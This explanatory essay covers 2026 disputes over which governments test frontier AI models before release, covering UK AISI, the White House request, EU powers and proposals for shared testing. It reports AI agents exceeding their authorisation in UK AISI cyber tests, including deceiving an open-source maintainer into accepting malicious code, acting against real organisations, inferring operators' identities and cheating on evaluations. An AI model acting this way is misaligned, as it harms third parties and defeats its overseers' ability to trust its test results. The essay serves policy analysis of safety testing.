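On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the White House had followed the same policy for each new frontier model.

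The record fits that statement only if the policy was about which government tests first. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic restricted that model to selected US organisations too, as Ticong points out. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. American testers may have seen both models first, but the British tests still went ahead.

Another possible reason for Anthropic's decision is what UK AISI found in cyber tests earlier in the summer. According to Ticong, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In one run, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and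 investigators found no harm.

Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. These changes might have delayed a British test of Mythos 5.1 without any request from Washington, but they would not explain why American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason.

The British government avoided a public quarrel with Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said UK AISI continued to work closely with the company and pointed to the institute's recent test of Astra.

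The reported reversal came on 11 October. The Telegraph wrote that the administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it "a big win for the UK". Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting the original request, so it is unclear what access to Google's models was restored.

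### What was confirmed, and which models Britain tested next

UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this, and Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to American organisations.

Reports of the request rely on several unnamed sources, including officials from both governments. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The evidence linking the request to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic's decision, but Politico reported a request, and said only that Anthropic appeared to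 have complied so far.

The evidence for the reversal was thin at first. Reuters attributed the news entirely to the Telegraph, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic's next major release provided better evidence. The company launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the models' system card and lists a section on testing by UK AISI. Anthropic publishes these cards alongside its releases, so the institute almost certainly had access before the launch. The section is in the chapter on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it does not establish that the institute also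 tested for biological or cyber risks.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes, on simulated computer networks | System card from Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | UK AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | British government statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Press reports of the White House request |
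| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes, at least on alignment | Section listed in the system card |

The September models are the hardest to classify. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, links the request to these models and counts Anthropic's refusal over Opus 5.5 as its second within a month. Neither company confirmed this.

### What the EU can demand by law

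Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, a legal power that Britain and the United States lack. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model to check whether a provider is complying, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

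The Commission generally cannot use Article 92 to demand a test of a model before release, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market. It may still learn that an unreleased model exists, because providers must notify it within two weeks once they know that a model will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the Commission a safety report by the time they launch a model, but neither the notice nor the report gives European officials access to the model.

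These rules are hard to apply to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not offer it to European organisations in September, which suggests it was not on the EU market. But Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, was on general release. The Commission could argue that the two are one model and that its powers therefore cover both versions. Anthropic could reply that it never placed Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, on the European market.

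In practice, Europe was also negotiating for access. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still did not have Mythos 5.1.

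## Should testing be shared among governments or controlled by the home government?

The White House reportedly restored UK AISI's access in October 2026, but it announced no rule about who should test the next model. Officials and researchers take four main positions on what such a rule should be.

### Four positions

The White House wants the home government to test models first and then decide who tests them next. According to Stan, a senior official explained the request to hold models back from UK AISI by saying, "Because they're American companies."

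Britain favours parallel testing by close allies. In 2026, UK AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute and issued a joint statement with Germany on managing the risks of advanced AI. That July, it and CAISI published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found to be behind the leading closed American models. Both governments were testing a foreign model. If China applied Washington's rule to its own companies, American testers would have to wait for Beijing to get pre-release access to a model like Kimi K3.

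Network members share testing methods, which the AI Security Institute expects will make evaluations easier to compare. If testing were fully shared, a member would also accept another member's results instead of repeating the test, much as countries recognise each other's product certificates. The Network's founding texts don't commit members to doing this.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body that would inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries without an AI industry would probably gain the most, because they would no longer depend on another government's assurances. But the United States and China would have to open their most valuable models to inspectors from rival countries. None of the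 main proposals now under discussion would create such a body.

### The case for national control

A test changes little unless someone can act on the result, and the home government has the most power to do that. Anthropic withdrew two models when the US government imposed export controls in June 2026. Britain could restrict a model at home, but it could not stop an American company from releasing it elsewhere. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI would need legislation to compel a company to share a model. This is a good argument for making sure the home government gets the results, but it doesn't show that the home government should decide who else may test.

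Governments also know things that private testers don't. In an October 2024 post, UK AISI argued that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" for judging national security risks. A tester can't judge a model's answer about a nuclear weapon without knowing the correct answer, which is often secret. But Britain has nuclear weapons too, and it has exchanged information about them with the United States under a treaty since 1958. Secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to involve all ten members of the Network in nuclear tests, but a weak reason to exclude Britain. Secrecy matters less in biology, where much of the relevant science is public and civilian biologists already write many of the test questions.

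The White House's stated reason was that it needed time to secure American systems. Britain's experience suggests that early access is useful for defence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots that helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems.

However, making UK AISI wait while American agencies patch their software is a useful precaution only if the model, or knowledge of what it can do, might leak from London, or if officials worry about how the British government would use it. The argument hardly applies to biological weapons, because a 30-day review is long enough to patch software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

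Whether governments should share testing depends a lot on the risk of leaks, because each additional tester means more accounts, staff and logs to protect. Testers can also cause harm without leaking anything, as UK AISI found in the summer of 2026.

### UK AISI's incident

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Testers had given the agents internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools, and some agents had used it against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the *Incident Report* the institute published on 4 August.

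The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. By 1 October it had made all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as a first phase. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) described the incident as serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

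The pause was still in force when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Even with early access, UK AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on that model.

The institute had some warning that agents could be hard to contain. In April, it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

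The incident is evidence for limiting how many organisations run powerful agents with internet access and weakened safeguards, but weaker evidence for limiting testing to one country. The institute called it one of several such incidents across the sector, and the White House finalised its own voluntary tests of hacking ability weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A security standard required of every tester, including American ones, would address the problem more directly than a rule about nationality.

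### The case for sharing

The harms that governments fear most cross borders. A pathogen built using an American model could spread to countries whose governments had no say in the model's release, and a hacker can attack a British hospital from anywhere.

Expertise is also scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to run more thorough ones. That is sensible, but a small institute that followed this advice would probably still have to rely on someone else for an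 expensive biological trial.

UK AISI's record suggests that it finds real problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to do illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and the testers identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. In February 2026, the institute published an automated way to generate "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

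These numbers don't show whether other testers would have missed what UK AISI found. Measuring that would require comparing UK AISI's reports with CAISI's on the same models. Outsiders have had less chance to make that comparison since US officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

There is better evidence that a second tester can catch mistakes in the first one's methods. In the Network's exercises, teams found errors when they compared logs. UK AISI's more recent work shows that testing errors can make a model look either more or less capable than it is. In July 2026, the institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate their apparent skill. It also found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, so a tester who sets a low limit may miss a dangerous ability. A tester working alone might make either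 mistake for years without noticing.

If governments don't share testing, a country with no frontier developer has to trust the home government. A government that wants to know whether a covered frontier model threatens its power grid can't see the American threshold or the test result. UK AISI can help such governments by publishing findings that any government can read and act on. On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House's request, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people then install.

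### Duplicated work, delay and conflicting results

It is useful for two institutes to give the same model some of the same questions, for the reasons above, but allies don't need to duplicate every test. UK AISI could concentrate on breaking safeguards, where it has a strong record, while American agencies run the tests that depend on American secrets. They could also write up their results together, as they did for Kimi K3.

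Delay is a more serious objection for companies, which may lose customers to a competitor while they wait. But the length of the delay depends on whether governments test in parallel or in turn. If the US government uses its full 30 days and UK AISI needs three weeks, testing would take 51 days in turn but 30 in parallel. The White House's rule therefore makes allied testing slower than it needs to be.

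Conflicting results are the hardest problem. Singapore and South Korea got quite different scores for the same agent, and two governments could easily disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A developer might then quote whichever result suited it.

When test results conflict, governments could act on the more worrying one until the testers have explained the difference, since a low score may be an underestimate. High scores can also be wrong, and the cheating that UK AISI found is a reason not to apply this rule mechanically. To explain the difference, the testers would have to read each other's records of what the model did. If only one government tests, there are no conflicting results to resolve, but the error may still be there.

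### How much of a biological-weapons test can governments share?

"Sharing a test" can mean sharing its methods, its questions, its results or access to the model, and these forms of sharing carry very different risks. Canada's institute would withhold sensitive test details, partly to prevent misuse and partly because a model that has seen the questions in training will score misleadingly high. The table applies that principle to each part of a biological test.

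| Part of the test | With the whole Network | With a few trusted allies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as how to recruit participants and grade answers | Almost all | All | Low |
| Questions | Harmless examples | Most, on secure systems | They can reveal which steps are difficult, and models may learn the answers |
| Results | The overall conclusion and how certain it is | Detailed scores and selected logs | Logs may contain usable instructions |
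| Model access | The public version, after release | A version that doesn't refuse, before release | The model could give its tester dangerous help |

The case for sharing is strongest for testing methods. A description of how to run an uplift trial can help every institute without telling anyone how to make a weapon. The Network left uplift trials and expert red-teaming out of its first guidance, but it could add them without seeing any dangerous test questions.

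Testers can also publish some findings safely. In October 2026, UK AISI examined open protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. It found this safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. Governments can use that finding when deciding how to regulate such models, and it gives little help to attackers.

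National control is easiest to justify for test questions and logs. Even so, two allies could each write their own secret questions, test the same model and exchange only their conclusions. Matching conclusions would be stronger evidence than one test run twice, because a flaw in one set of questions would be unlikely to affect the other. If the conclusions differed, a few security-cleared experts could read the logs at the institute that produced them.

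Foreign governments can test a model without holding a copy of it, because their testers can use an account while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The account still needs strong protection, especially if the model behind it doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

### Who checks a secret standard?

Keeping a standard secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to stay just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 on this point. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. There are also no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive such a model early.

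The federation proposes two remedies. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. The centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency.

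These changes would probably catch some technical errors, but they would take some extra time. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would appoint the people who check one of its own agencies. The assessors would therefore be less clearly independent of the government than of AI companies. Allies would gain little unless Washington also let them see the assessments. Giving UK AISI's cleared staff access to the benchmark would provide a more independent check, but the federation's proposal relies on American centres.

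### What the current proposals would change

Three major proposals in Congress would move the United States further towards national control: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

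If companies needed an American regulator's approval, American testers would no longer have to rely entirely on companies' goodwill. British testers still would, and companies might be more reluctant to share models with them if American officials objected.

Meanwhile, companies have begun to let private evaluators work in-house. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

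Embedded evaluators can study a model long before its release and see how the company uses it internally, which a government institute with three weeks' access usually can't. They don't represent any government, so they partly avoid the argument about which country goes first. But they depend on the company's agreement and generally lack the secret knowledge needed for some weapons tests, so they would usefully supplement a government laboratory but not replace it.

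UK AISI is also trying to influence how companies develop their models, because it thinks serious risks now emerge during development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers and with other technical bodies such as CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute hopes this work will later inform formal standards, but it isn't asking for mandatory rules. The work could give whoever does the testing a common set of practices to check, though it would not give UK AISI access to any model.

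Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further and argue that UK AISI should depend less on early access, since the 17-day interruption showed that Britain can't take it for granted. They want the institute to help private testing firms become trusted providers, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify. They also want it to do more research on verification, which means checking claims about how a company developed or tested an AI system. Verification could make mutual recognition more realistic, because a government that can confirm how a foreign institute ran a test has less reason to repeat it. The British government has promised support for this work but has not yet given details.

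Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to negotiate an agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026) reports that the Compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks.

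"Independent" could mean independent of the developer, in which case an American agency checking an American model would qualify. It could also mean independent of the home government, which would require a foreign or international tester. The White House could accept the first meaning without changing its policy, but the second would give UK AISI and similar institutes a much stronger claim to access.

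The G20 includes China, which is not a member of the Network. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal. Broader membership would make an agreement more valuable but would probably weaken its wording on testing, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other examine its unreleased models. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

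Britain has also put these talks ahead of dedicated AI legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until that changes, UK AISI will enter the negotiations without a legal right to test any of the models they cover.
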